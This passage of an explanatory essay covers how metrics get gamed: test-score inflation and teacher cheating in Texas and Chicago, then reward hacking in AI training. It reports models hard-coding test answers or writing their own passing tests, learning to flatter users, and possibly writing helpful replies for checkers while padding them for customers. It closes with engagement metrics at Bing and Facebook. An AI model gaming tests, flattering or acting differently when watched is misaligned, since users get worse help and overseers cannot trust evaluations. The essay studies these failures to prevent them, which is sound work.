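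Two studies, one of four states in the 1990s and one of 26 states from 2003 to 2005, each found that gains on state tests exceeded gains on NAEP by 0.08 standard deviations every two years. *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared 628 pairs of two-year changes between 2009 and 2024, excluding the pandemic years, and found a smaller average gap of 0.05. In the comparisons from 2015 onwards, scores rose by an average of 0.029 every two years on state tests but fell by 0.018 on NAEP, so whether schools seemed to be improving depended on the test.

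Reardon and colleagues don't treat the gap as proof of inflation, because pupils may have learned material that only the state tests cover. They also show how imprecise an audit can be. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per grade and subject in a typical state, and less than half of the variation in its measured two-year changes reflects real differences between states. The slight fall in Kentucky could easily have been a slight rise, though NAEP would probably have detected a gain as large as the one on the state test.

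### How schools raised their scores

Some schools taught more or better, which exploits neither of the two faults that Messick described in measures. If pupils read better, their scores should rise on any sound reading test.

Schools also moved time from untested topics to tested ones. This exploits construct underrepresentation, which means that the test covers only part of what it is meant to measure. Pupils may really learn the tested topics, but the score doesn't fall when they learn less of everything else.

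Coaching pupils on question format exploits construct-irrelevant variance, because pupils gain marks by knowing the test rather than the subject. Texas made this easy by publishing its questions after each exam and setting very similar ones the next year, with the same terminology and style of graphics. Some schools hired outside contractors to help. Practising on the actual questions makes scores less accurate, but the National Research Council points out that getting used to a format can make them more accurate by calming anxious pupils whose scores used to be too low.

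Schools can also raise their average by changing who takes the test. They can place weak pupils in special education, where their scores may not count, or make them repeat a year, which raises the average of the grade they would have entered. These gains are unrelated to teaching, so they too are construct-irrelevant variance. NAEP results can also be affected. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas was excluding more pupils with disabilities, holding more pupils back and losing more pupils who dropped out, and warn that this may have inflated even the small NAEP gains.

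The rule that turns scores into a metric can itself create incentives. Officials often judged schools by the share of pupils who passed, which doesn't count progress unless it carries a pupil over the pass mark. This gives teachers an incentive to concentrate on pupils just below the mark and neglect those far below or safely above. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, found signs of this among fifth-graders in Chicago. After the city introduced its own accountability rules in 1996, and again after No Child Left Behind took effect there in 2002, scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. C-SAIL, a research centre on school standards, recommends counting as many levels of achievement as possible and giving more weight to pupils' growth than to their level.

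### Cheating in Chicago

Some teachers and administrators falsified answers, a clear case of construct-irrelevant variance. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) looked for this cheating in Chicago, using pupils' answers to every question on the city's standard reading and maths tests from 1993 to 2000.

Jacob and Levitt's "Rotten Apples" looked for two signs of cheating by Chicago teachers. One was a large gain that vanished the following year, which is what would happen if the pupils had never learned the material. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain from 0 for the smallest in the city to 1 for the largest, and calculated g₁² + (1 − g₂)², where g₁ is this year's rank and g₂ is next year's. A class that goes from 0.95 to 0.05 scores about 1.8 out of 2. A class with an excellent teacher might go from 0.95 to an ordinary 0.5, and would score about 1.15.

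Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating. One was a gain in test scores that vanished the next year, and the other was a strange pattern of answers, such as half a weak class giving identical correct answers to the five hardest questions. The two signs were barely related in most classes, but vanishing gains were far more common among the classes with the strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt took this excess as their estimate of cheating, which came to 4–5% of classrooms a year. The true figure is probably higher, because when they tested the method by altering six answers for half the pupils in a class, it caught the change less than 60% of the time.

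Teachers also cheated more when they had more to gain. From 1996 Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon began holding back pupils who scored below a minimum. Cheating then rose sharply, but only in low-achieving classes. Teachers cheated most often for pupils somewhat below the national average, for whom a few more correct answers could be enough to reach a cutoff.

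In 2002 the city let Jacob and Levitt retest more than 100 classes a few weeks after the normal exam, under conditions that prevented cheating. They chose the classes in advance using the two signs. The table gives the average gain since the previous year, in points on the test's own scale. The citywide average gain in reading on the normal exam was 14.3 points.

| Classes | Gain on the first test | Gain on the retest |
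|---|---|---|
| Large reading gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without large reading gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large reading gains and ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random, reading and maths combined | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The classes in the second row seem to have had weak teachers who cheated to look average. Their pupils may have been the worst off, since a falsified score can hide a child's need for help. *Do the Cheated Ever Prosper?* reports some evidence that pupils whose middle-school answers had been altered were more likely than similar pupils to drop out of high school.

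These results bear on value-added scores, which some American school systems later used to judge individual teachers. A value-added score measures the difference between pupils' results and those that their earlier scores predict, which the school systems attribute to the teacher. This is fairer than comparing raw averages, because it doesn't punish teachers for taking on pupils who start behind. But a teacher who cheats would score well, and the next year's teacher would score badly because the pupils' earlier scores were inflated. The retest also offers some support for judging teachers by gains, since the classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept nearly all of those gains. However, a value-added score can't by itself distinguish those classes from the ones in the first row.

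### The case for high-stakes tests

The education researcher Richard Phelps accepts that score inflation is real and common but disputes its cause. In *Source of Lake Wobegon* he blames lax security, and calls the evidence that high stakes produce inflation "less than abundant". The Chicago study partly supports him. Teachers who gave the exam to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat, and teachers in Texas routinely gave exams to their own pupils. But cheating in Chicago also rose when the stakes rose, in the classes where the new rules put the most pressure on teachers. Better security would stop people from altering answer sheets, but it would do little to stop teachers from coaching pupils or neglecting topics.

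A stronger defence is that some of the gains were real. Fourth-grade maths scores in Texas rose on NAEP by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national gain. Accountability may explain some of this gain, though Texas didn't fully introduce its testing programme until 1994. Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores also rose on NAEP between 1994 and 1998. Critics objected that the state had excluded more pupils with disabilities, but a review reported by Education Week (1999) found the rise "clearly significant" even under the worst assumptions.

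State tests also remain informative about progress. Reardon and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for measurement error, the correlation between two-year changes on state tests and on NAEP is between 0.74 and 0.83. States that improve more on their own tests therefore usually improve more on NAEP too, even though state tests overstate the average improvement. Klein and colleagues suggest keeping large-scale testing, but using one set of measures for decisions about pupils and another, given by outsiders to a sample, for decisions about schools.

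The Texas state test results alone gave little reason for suspicion. In the 20 schools, average maths and reading scores on the test had a correlation of 0.85, which made the results look consistent. But the correlation between its maths averages and those on the other maths test was 0.02. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, argue that traditional methods of validating a test are inadequate for judging gains made under this kind of pressure. Chicago is a partial exception, because clumsy cheating left traces in the answers to the targeted test. But Jacob and Levitt had only a statistical suspicion until the retest, when the suspected classes' scores fell sharply.

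## Working out the behaviour a metric rewards

Chicago confirmed that some of its teachers were cheating only after years of inflated scores. A company choosing a metric for a chatbot can start earlier. Before any training, its developers can work out how a model could raise the metric, which of those ways training would probably find, and whom they would affect. The procedure has seven steps:

1. State the construct and how the company will use the metric.
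2. Write down exactly what the metric observes.
3. List every way a model could raise it.
4. Separate the ways that improve the construct from the ways that don't.
5. Ask which way is easiest for training to find.
6. Ask which users it would work on.
7. Name the result in one plain sentence.

### The steps applied to a bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank plans to train its customer service chatbot to raise the share of tickets marked as resolved, where each ticket records one customer's problem.

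The bank's managers might say the metric stands for "good service", which could mean speed, politeness or a solved problem. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, would have them choose one meaning and defend the choice before discussing any metric. Their example is fairness in lending. A lender can approve the same share of applicants in every group, or it can ensure that applicants who won't repay are equally likely to be refused in every group. Both are respectable measures of fairness, but in many of the simulations the paper cites, equal approval rates left the disadvantaged group worse off, because people took loans they couldn't afford and defaulted. For good service, the bank might settle on "the customer's problem is solved and stays solved".

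The next step is to check how the metric is counted. If the bank's software marks a ticket as resolved when the customer hasn't written for 48 hours, the metric counts every ticket where the customer stopped writing, whether or not the problem was solved.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models to solve programming problems. In one version, the prompt told the model that a "run_tests" function would check its code, but didn't supply the function. The model earned half a point if its code compiled and three more if the code passed either the real tests or a "run_tests" function the model had written itself. A model could therefore get full marks for a wrong answer by writing a test that accepts anything. A developer who described this metric as "share of tests passed" would miss the problem, but would probably see it after writing down which tests count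 and who supplies them.

The list of ways to raise the metric should be long and include some that seem silly. The bank's chatbot could solve the problem or explain clearly how the customer can solve it. It could also send a reply so long that the customer gives up, promise that somebody will call within three days, or tell the customer to phone a branch. Solving and explaining improve the construct, but tiring people out doesn't. Some items are harder to judge because they depend on the problem. Telling a customer to phone is right for a stolen card but wrong for a question the chatbot could have answered.

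Training strengthens behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally, so a developer can look for the easiest route to a high score by reading a sample of the untrained model's replies. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a test in which a small model wrote stories about an ancient forest and was secretly rewarded for using a particular word. "Forgotten" appeared in 8% of stories at the start and in half of them after 11 training steps. "Midnight" started at 1.6% and took 18 steps, and "ocean" started at 0.5% and took 44. "Tuesday", which doesn't naturally belong in such a story, started at 0.16% and still reached 48% after 100 steps. Common behaviour therefore spreads sooner, but rare behaviour can still spread, and a developer can easily miss it in a sample. At a rate of 0.16%, a sample of 300 stories would probably contain no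 "Tuesday".

The bank's chatbot probably writes over-long replies already, and disputed payments are hard to sort out, so it is more likely to learn to write long replies than to resolve disputes. Long replies would be most likely to make customers give up if they read English slowly, have little free time or assume the confusion is their own fault. A confident customer with more time would write back and keep the ticket open. If the chatbot can tell these customers apart from their messages, training could teach it to wear down only the ones who give up.

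The chatbot will learn to send customers with hard problems long replies until they stop writing. A manager can dispute this prediction or ask for a trial, whereas a warning about "possible misaligned incentives" would be much easier to approve without scrutiny. The team can also include the prediction in the written record of why it adopted the metric.

### What the two faults predict

A simple formula helps with the third and fourth steps:

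S = aV + cX

S is the score, V is how much of the construct a reply has, and X is how much it has of some irrelevant feature that affects the score. The weights a and c say how much each contributes. (In the earlier model of a lender's credit score, c was the cost of faking an input, which is a different quantity.)

If c is positive, adding X raises the score even when it does nothing for the user. This is construct-irrelevant variance, and we should expect the model to learn to add X. Let X be flattery, with a = 1 and c = 0.5, and suppose each unit of flattery replaces useful content and lowers V by 0.2. Adding a unit then raises the score by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so training favours flattery even though it makes the reply worse. Flattery would lower the score only if each unit reduced V by more than 0.5.

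The weight c can also be negative, which corresponds to what Messick called irrelevant difficulty. Training then removes the penalised behaviour. Meta AI's users seldom gave hearts to refusals, so a model trained on hearts alone would learn to refuse less often, whether or not refusing was right.

When a metric suffers from construct underrepresentation, we should expect the model to neglect whatever the metric leaves out. Suppose V has two parts, V₁ and V₂, and the metric counts only V₁. For a chatbot that helps people with their tax returns, V₁ might be a correct return this year and V₂ the user's ability to do the return alone next year. Teaching takes time and patience that could go into finishing the form. Wherever the two compete, training on V₁ sacrifices V₂. If they don't compete, the metric neither reduces V₂ nor protects it.

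Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a person who values several attributes of the world, all limited by a shared constraint, and a robot that maximises a score based on only some of them. They prove that every attribute the score leaves out must end at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use what that frees to raise an attribute the score counts, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have reached its final state.

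They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Suppose, with invented starting figures, that revenue and quality begin at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. The designers score only revenue and quality. As the system raises those two, total value rises at first, reaching 20 when all four are at 5, and anyone who checked then would judge the metric a success. If the system continues until diversity and well-being are at zero, revenue and quality are about 7.1 each and total value is 14.1, lower than at the start.

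Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under further conditions, the loss has no limit, provided the uncounted attribute can fall far enough. They also show that people can, in theory, avoid the loss by changing the score as the balance shifts. The proof depends on the shared constraint, so it applies best where time, attention or space is scarce, as in most conversations. Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) traces the link to work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on how to pay workers whose actions an employer can't fully observe.

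### How a small change of weights can flip the behaviour

Most companies, including OpenAI, train on several scores at once, so a team may expect a quality score to limit the influence of an approval signal. Whether it does depends on how the scores are combined.

In an invented example, a user asks about a business plan that has a serious flaw. A frank reply has a quality of 0.8 and gets a thumbs-up from 60% of users. A flattering reply has a quality of 0.3 and gets a thumbs-up from 75%. A model trained on thumbs-up alone learns to flatter. If the reward is instead wQ + (1 − w)T, where Q is quality, T is the thumbs-up rate and w is the weight on quality, the frank reply gets a reward of 0.6 + 0.2w and the flattering one gets 0.75 − 0.45w. These are equal when 0.65w = 0.15, or w = 3/13, which is about 0.23.

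| Weight on quality (w) | Reward for the frank reply | Reward for the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| 0.22 | 0.644 | 0.651 |
| 0.24 | 0.648 | 0.642 |
| 0.50 | 0.700 | 0.525 |

Lowering the weight from 0.24 to 0.22 would look like a minor adjustment in a list of settings, but it changes which reply earns the higher reward. The two rewards are so close near the threshold that training would favour one reply only weakly, though even a weak preference can matter over a long training run.

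The threshold also varies from one conversation to another. It equals the flattering reply's lead in thumbs-up divided by the sum of that lead and the frank reply's lead in quality. Suppose 40% of users who share a poem give a thumbs-up to a frank reply and 80% to a flattering one. With the same gap in quality, the threshold is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. A company that sets w at 0.3 would then train its chatbot to be frank about business plans and to flatter poets. The sixth step covers particular users because an average over all conversations could easily hide this difference.

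All of this assumes that the quality score is right. Suppose instead that an automated judge supplies it and is partly misled by the flattering reply, rating it 0.75 when its true quality is 0.3. The weight on quality needed to keep the frank reply ahead then rises to 0.75. If the judge rates the flattering reply above 0.8, no weight on quality is enough.

Reward models sometimes score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The figure might differ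 for replies a chatbot writes without being told whether to agree. But these questions had known answers, so the replies should have been easier to score than a poem or a business plan, where a reward model has less to go on.

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to the people whose preferences the reward models learned. They conjecture, but haven't tested, that the gap will be larger when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because someone who holds a misconception will like seeing it confirmed. If they are right, the gap should be larger for models trained on thumbs-up ratings, where the person asking is always the person rating.

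### Seven common metrics

The table shows the procedure applied to seven metrics. The middle column gives the gaming behaviour that a model would probably learn most easily in training, and the right-hand column gives a part of the construct that the metric leaves out.

| Metric | Behaviour it would teach | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up rate | Agree with users, praise them and sign off warmly | Whether the advice works once the user acts on it |
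| Session length | Spread one answer over several messages and end each with a question | The value of the user's time |
| Next-day return | Leave tasks slightly unfinished and encourage a daily habit | Whether the user could now manage alone |
| Votes between two answers | Look longer, neater and surer than the other answer | Errors that voters can't spot |
| Share of tickets marked resolved | Discourage people from writing back | Whether the problem is solved |
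| Number of errors reported, where fewer is better | Make mistakes hard to notice or tedious to report | Errors that nobody reports |
| Share of tests passed | Recognise the tests and supply the expected answers | Every case the tests don't cover |

Most of these rows are predictions from the way each metric works, so they need checking. The last row has the strongest evidence. In another version of their experiment, Deng and colleagues showed the model a few example tests along with each problem. For a problem about colouring a grid, one program returned 580986 for a five-by-five grid, the right answers for two smaller grids, and zero for everything else.

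The row on errors shows why the exact definition matters. If the metric counts the errors that users report in a chatbot's work, a lower count is better, and the chatbot gains by hiding its errors. A company might use the same name for a count of the errors that a code-checking model finds in other people's programs. A higher count would then be better, and the model would gain by reporting trivial faults or inventing them.

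Another problem with session length is that a long conversation is at best a means to an end. A team might reasonably add a small reward for each message to encourage thoroughness, since a user with a complicated question may need an hour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple case in which even a small reward for a means completely changes the best strategy. An agent can get a small reward for staying at an intermediate stage, or a large one for reaching the goal, after which it gets nothing for a long time. If the agent maximises its average reward, its best strategy can be to stay at the intermediate stage forever. A chatbot that gets a small reward per message and a large one for finishing a task is in a similar position if finishing tends to end the conversation.

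### When training stops short of the maximum

One objection to this procedure is that it assumes the model maximises its metric, which rarely happens in real training. Companies stop training early, and they usually add a penalty that grows as the model's replies become less like those of the starting model, so a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings won't compliment the user in every reply.

Shapira and colleagues show why the reasoning still works in a weaker form. They use the standard mathematical description of training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model to work out how the share of a given behaviour changes. If all flattering replies earn one reward and all frank ones another, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(βg), where g is the flattering reward minus the frank one and β is the strength of the optimisation, which is higher when the penalty is weaker.

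In the business-plan case with thumbs-up alone, g is 0.15. Suppose the starting model flatters 10% of the time. Flattery rises to 11% at β = 1, 33% at β = 10 and 69% at β = 20. All three models have moved towards flattery, though none has reached the maximum. With a weight of 0.25 on quality, the frank reply scores 0.0125 higher than the flattering one, and flattery falls from 10% to about 8% at β = 20.

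This suggests an easy test. A developer can collect replies from the starting model, sort them by whether they show a behaviour such as flattery, and compare the average scores. If flattering replies score higher, a little training should increase flattery. Shapira and colleagues checked the prediction by having a model write several replies to each question and keeping the one with the highest score. On questions where agreeing replies had the higher average, the kept reply agreed with the user's mistake more often as the number of replies grew, while on the other questions it agreed less often. They had measured the averages on replies from a different model, which makes the result more impressive.

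Comparing average scores can fail under strong optimisation. If most flattering replies score badly but a few score extremely well, weak training would reduce flattery because its average score is low, but strong training would teach the model to copy the few that score well. Developers should therefore read the highest-scoring replies as well as compare averages.

### Why the same metric can give different results

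What a model learns depends on much more than the metric, including which model the developers start with, what it happens to try and how they run the training. This limits how well the procedure can predict when a model will learn the behaviour a metric rewards.

Some models learn to game a metric much more readily than others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to make models cheat on coding problems to study reward hacking, the usual name for gaming behaviour in reinforcement learning. Models in the Qwen 3 family learned to cheat very slowly unless the researchers asked them to look for tricks. When the researchers trained models on examples of cheating, the GPT-OSS family generalised the behaviour to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 did. Earlier training matters too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related DeepSeek models on identical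 tasks and finds far more gaming in the one trained with reinforcement learning.

Deng and colleagues compared 325 training runs that varied in model size, problem order, attempts per problem and learning rate. For each run, they recorded the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts gamed the tests. A model that gamed more at the start could take longer to reach that point. Models reached it sooner when they had more attempts at each problem, probably because they had more chances to find a trick. In these experiments, starting with easy problems, as many developers routinely do, also made models reach it sooner.

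These results complicate the fifth step. In the version with visible tests, wrong programs that happened to pass those tests were fairly common at the start. Programs with the answers written in were much rarer, but they eventually took over. Counting how often each behaviour appears in the starting model therefore gives only a reasonable first guess at which one will take over.

Prime Intellect's experiments help explain why frequency isn't the only factor. The reward had the same form as wQ + (1 − w)T, with one part for following the instructions and a hidden part for using the word "silver". The word spread fastest when the instructions were almost impossible to satisfy in full, reaching half of the replies after 38 steps. It took 47 steps when the task was so easy that the model already got full marks, and 77 when the task was moderately hard and the model could still improve. When a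 model can't raise its score any further by doing the task better, it can only do so by gaming the metric. The bank should therefore expect more long, wearying replies if it trains its chatbot on problems the chatbot can't solve.

In the same experiments, the researchers tried to fix this by adding a rule against any word containing the letter "v", which rules out "silver". The model used "silver" even more, apparently because so many ordinary words contain a "v" that the rule limited the honest part of the score to a low maximum. The model had only about a billion parameters, and using a forbidden word is much simpler than flattery, so the exact figures won't carry over to a commercial chatbot.

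Penalties for drifting from the starting model help. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, proposes optimising the metric while keeping the model close to a reference behaviour that people already accept, and reports better results than earlier methods. However, an overall penalty also holds back improvements. Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower penalty that subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the business-plan case, subtracting 0.15 from the flattering reply's reward would exactly cancel its lead. But the developers would need a reliable detector of flattery, and a model in training may learn to flatter in ways that the detector misses.

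The outcome is predictable to some extent. Deng and colleagues fitted a simple simulation to ten training runs on a small model and used it to forecast eight ways of training a larger one. Its forecasts of when gaming would take over were off by 11% on average, compared with 24% for estimates from five real runs of the larger model, because repeated runs of the same training vary so much. The researchers then used the simulation to choose the order of the problems, which almost doubled the time before gaming took over. All the runs used the same pool of problems and loopholes that the researchers already knew about, so the simulation could predict when a known trick would spread but could not be used to find new ones. People still have to list the tricks, which is the third step, before the simulation can be used.

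### Being rewarded and wanting the reward

The last objection is that training a chatbot on thumbs-up doesn't necessarily make it want thumbs-up. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin gets better at spotting rubbish and picking it up, but there is no particular reason for it to start caring about the button that delivers the reward. Similarly, evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, but very few animals think about descendants.

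Turner is right about the inference, but the procedure doesn't depend on it. The bank's chatbot may come to send long replies without any concept of a ticket. Turner accepts that asking which behaviour would earn a high reward is useful, mainly for generating possible failures whose mechanism people can then examine, and the first six steps try to do only that.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that several motives would all produce behaviour that earns a high reward. Which motive a model has starts to matter when circumstances change. For example, one chatbot might flatter out of habit, and another because it has worked out that its raters like flattery. They would look the same in training, but if they came to believe that new raters disliked flattery, only the second would stop.

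Turner's *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* argues that models that hard-code test answers are gaming the task rather than pursuing the reward signal itself. It cites an Anthropic experiment that nudged Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But by 2025 Turner thought reward-seeking somewhat more likely than in 2022, partly because language models read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that training can strengthen.

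Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI have since found a way to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite messages. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain style of code and that OpenAI's leaders preferred the alternative, and the other learned the reverse. The copies show this dependence if each writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers. When the researchers tested successive stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, the difference between the copies grew as the run went on. In tests of honesty, the late-stage model's willingness to break a promise also depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

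Højmark and colleagues stress that gaming and reward-seeking can occur without each other. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, and a reward-seeker may behave well under a good grader. But a reward-seeker makes a trial run harder to interpret. Suppose the bank trains a small trial model on resolved tickets and checks its replies for padding. If the model has worked out that the checkers dislike padding, it may write short, helpful replies for them and go back to long ones with customers.

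## Clicks and time spent in feeds and search

Search engines and social media companies optimised engagement long before anyone trained a chatbot on it. Their A/B tests and leaked documents, along with outside audits, supply much of the evidence about what engagement metrics reward. This is why engagement became the standard example of a metric that can rise while the service gets worse.

### A bug that improved Bing's figures

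A bug in an A/B test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave some users very poor search results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Users had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked relevant next to the bad results. Bing's executives had set long-term goals for its share of all searches and its revenue per search, and anyone who judged the test by those goals would have kept the bug.

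Kohavi and his colleagues at Microsoft found the trouble by splitting the total into three factors:

queries per month = number of users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 users have 10 sessions each in a month, with 2 queries per session, or 20,000 queries in total. If worse results raise queries per session to 2.3 and reduce sessions per user to 9.7, the total rises by almost 12% to 22,310. This looks like growth, although people are working harder and coming back less.

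The number of users can't be used to compare versions in an A/B test, because the developers decide how many people get each one. Queries per session should fall, since a good search engine answers people quickly, but a fall is an improvement only if people found the answer, because they also stop searching when they give up. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back. Bing made sessions per user a key part of how it judges experiments, and *Introduction and Motivation*, by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, describes weighing revenue against it.

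This works well for search because people usually arrive with a task and can go to a competitor if they can't finish it on Bing. Someone scrolling through a feed often has no task to finish, so it is much harder to tell whether a long visit went well.

### When people take more than they want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. The host sees that the bowl is empty and refills it, though some guests were hoping the host would take it away. In their mathematical model, a company wants to benefit its users but can see only how much they consume.

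The model splits each user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and counts only what benefits the forward-looking one. Three properties of the content matter:

- Value (v) is the average benefit of an item while the user is still interested.
- Span (q) is the chance, after each item, that the user is still interested.
- Moreishness (p) is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to.

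Each item also costs the user W, the worth of whatever they could have been doing instead. Users stay interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gain v − W from each. They would then like to leave, but they can't until an item fails to hook them. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings no benefit. Adding the two phases gives:

items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

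net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The forward-looking self decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected net benefit is negative. The table gives four invented feeds as worked examples, with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | Span (q) | Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 9 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 19 |
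| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.86 | 11 | 4 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Making the feed interesting for longer raises consumption from 6 items to 11, and so does making it harder to put down, or more "moreish". But the first change more than doubles the user's benefit, while the second more than halves it. An A/B test that counted items would show the same result for both. The last row may explain why heavy users sometimes delete their accounts. As the feed gets more moreish, consumption climbs until visiting is no longer worth it and the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only moreishness, the setting with the highest consumption leaves the user with no net benefit.

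Engagement can mislead even when nobody acts on impulse. If p = 0 and span rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while value falls from 3 to 1.5, consumption doubles from 5 items to 10, but net benefit halves from 10 to 5. This happens when someone who needed one short instructional video watches a long series instead. The Bing bug had a similar effect.

In the model, the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that is best for users only if it is more moreish, or has a longer span and a lower value. When nothing is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable, maximising engagement is close to the best a company can do. Removing all moreishness wouldn't solve the problem, because content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable too.

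A company could estimate moreishness by asking users how long they meant to stay and comparing their answers with how long they actually stayed. But the difference would be a poor target, because it would be zero for a service that nobody used.

The model assumes that people correctly predict the downsides of a visit, so nobody keeps returning when visits leave them worse off. It also leaves out the way past use can make people want more, as in addiction. Real users could therefore fare worse than the model predicts.

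### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mosseri, the head of Facebook's News Feed, announced a change to how it ordered posts in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those higher up. It would also show more from friends and family and less from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. The change appeared to be what critics of engagement metrics had been asking for.

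In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported from internal documents that Facebook was also worried about a fall in comments, likes and reshares during 2017. Its new metric, "meaningful social interactions", gave one point for a like, five for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or reshare. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how the people involved were connected. Before those multipliers, four significant comments earned 120 points, more than a hundred likes. The points were the same whether the commenters were comforting a bereaved friend or insulting one another, so starting an argument was an obvious way to raise the score.

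That autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while articles on self-care and animals struggled. One BuzzFeed list, about things white people supposedly say, had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed had lost traffic because of the change, so Peretti wasn't a neutral witness. But Facebook's own researchers heard similar complaints from political parties in several countries. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. These are people's own accounts of their motives, and parties may like having an algorithm to blame. Still, they describe an effect that the Bing case lacks, because Facebook's metric affected what people wrote as well as which posts Facebook showed, much as the Texas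 test affected what schools taught.

In Facebook's internal tests in August 2018, time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and comments declined more slowly. Users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. The number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved, but in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

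Facebook's data scientists later focused on the part of the formula that promoted posts people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening it for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Staff then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it substantially lowered the "meaningful social interactions" metric. Facebook was now keeping a known fault to protect a metric it had introduced to improve people's conversations.

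Outside researchers have mostly found changes in the direction the documents suggest, though none could observe the ranking directly. In *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, Shaw used Meta's data on American news sharing from 2017 to 2019. Unreliable articles got more engagement than reliable ones, by a margin that was stable before the update and jumped when it arrived. Shaw attributes the jump to the feed connecting people more closely with others who share their views, and estimates that each 1% increase in that tendency widened the margin by 0.41%. The estimate assumes that the update affected news sharing only in this way.

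*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) draws on 193 million posts from pages and groups that about 1,100 Americans followed. It concludes that Facebook's 2018 algorithm change greatly increased the political share of posts by reducing non-political ones. But it measured what those pages and groups posted, not what Facebook put in anyone's feed. Another study found that people shared posts from local Republican parties twice as much as posts from local Democratic parties in 2019 (UPI, 2022). The researchers said they couldn't establish the cause without seeing the algorithm, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*.

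*Trends in the Diffusion of Misinformation on Social Media* (2018), however, found that interactions with a set of fake-news sites fell by more than half on Facebook after the 2016 election, while they kept rising on Twitter. The data end in July 2018, only six months after the update. Facebook was also fighting false news in other ways during that period, so these interactions could have fallen even while its ranking formula rewarded anger.

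### An audit of Twitter's ranking

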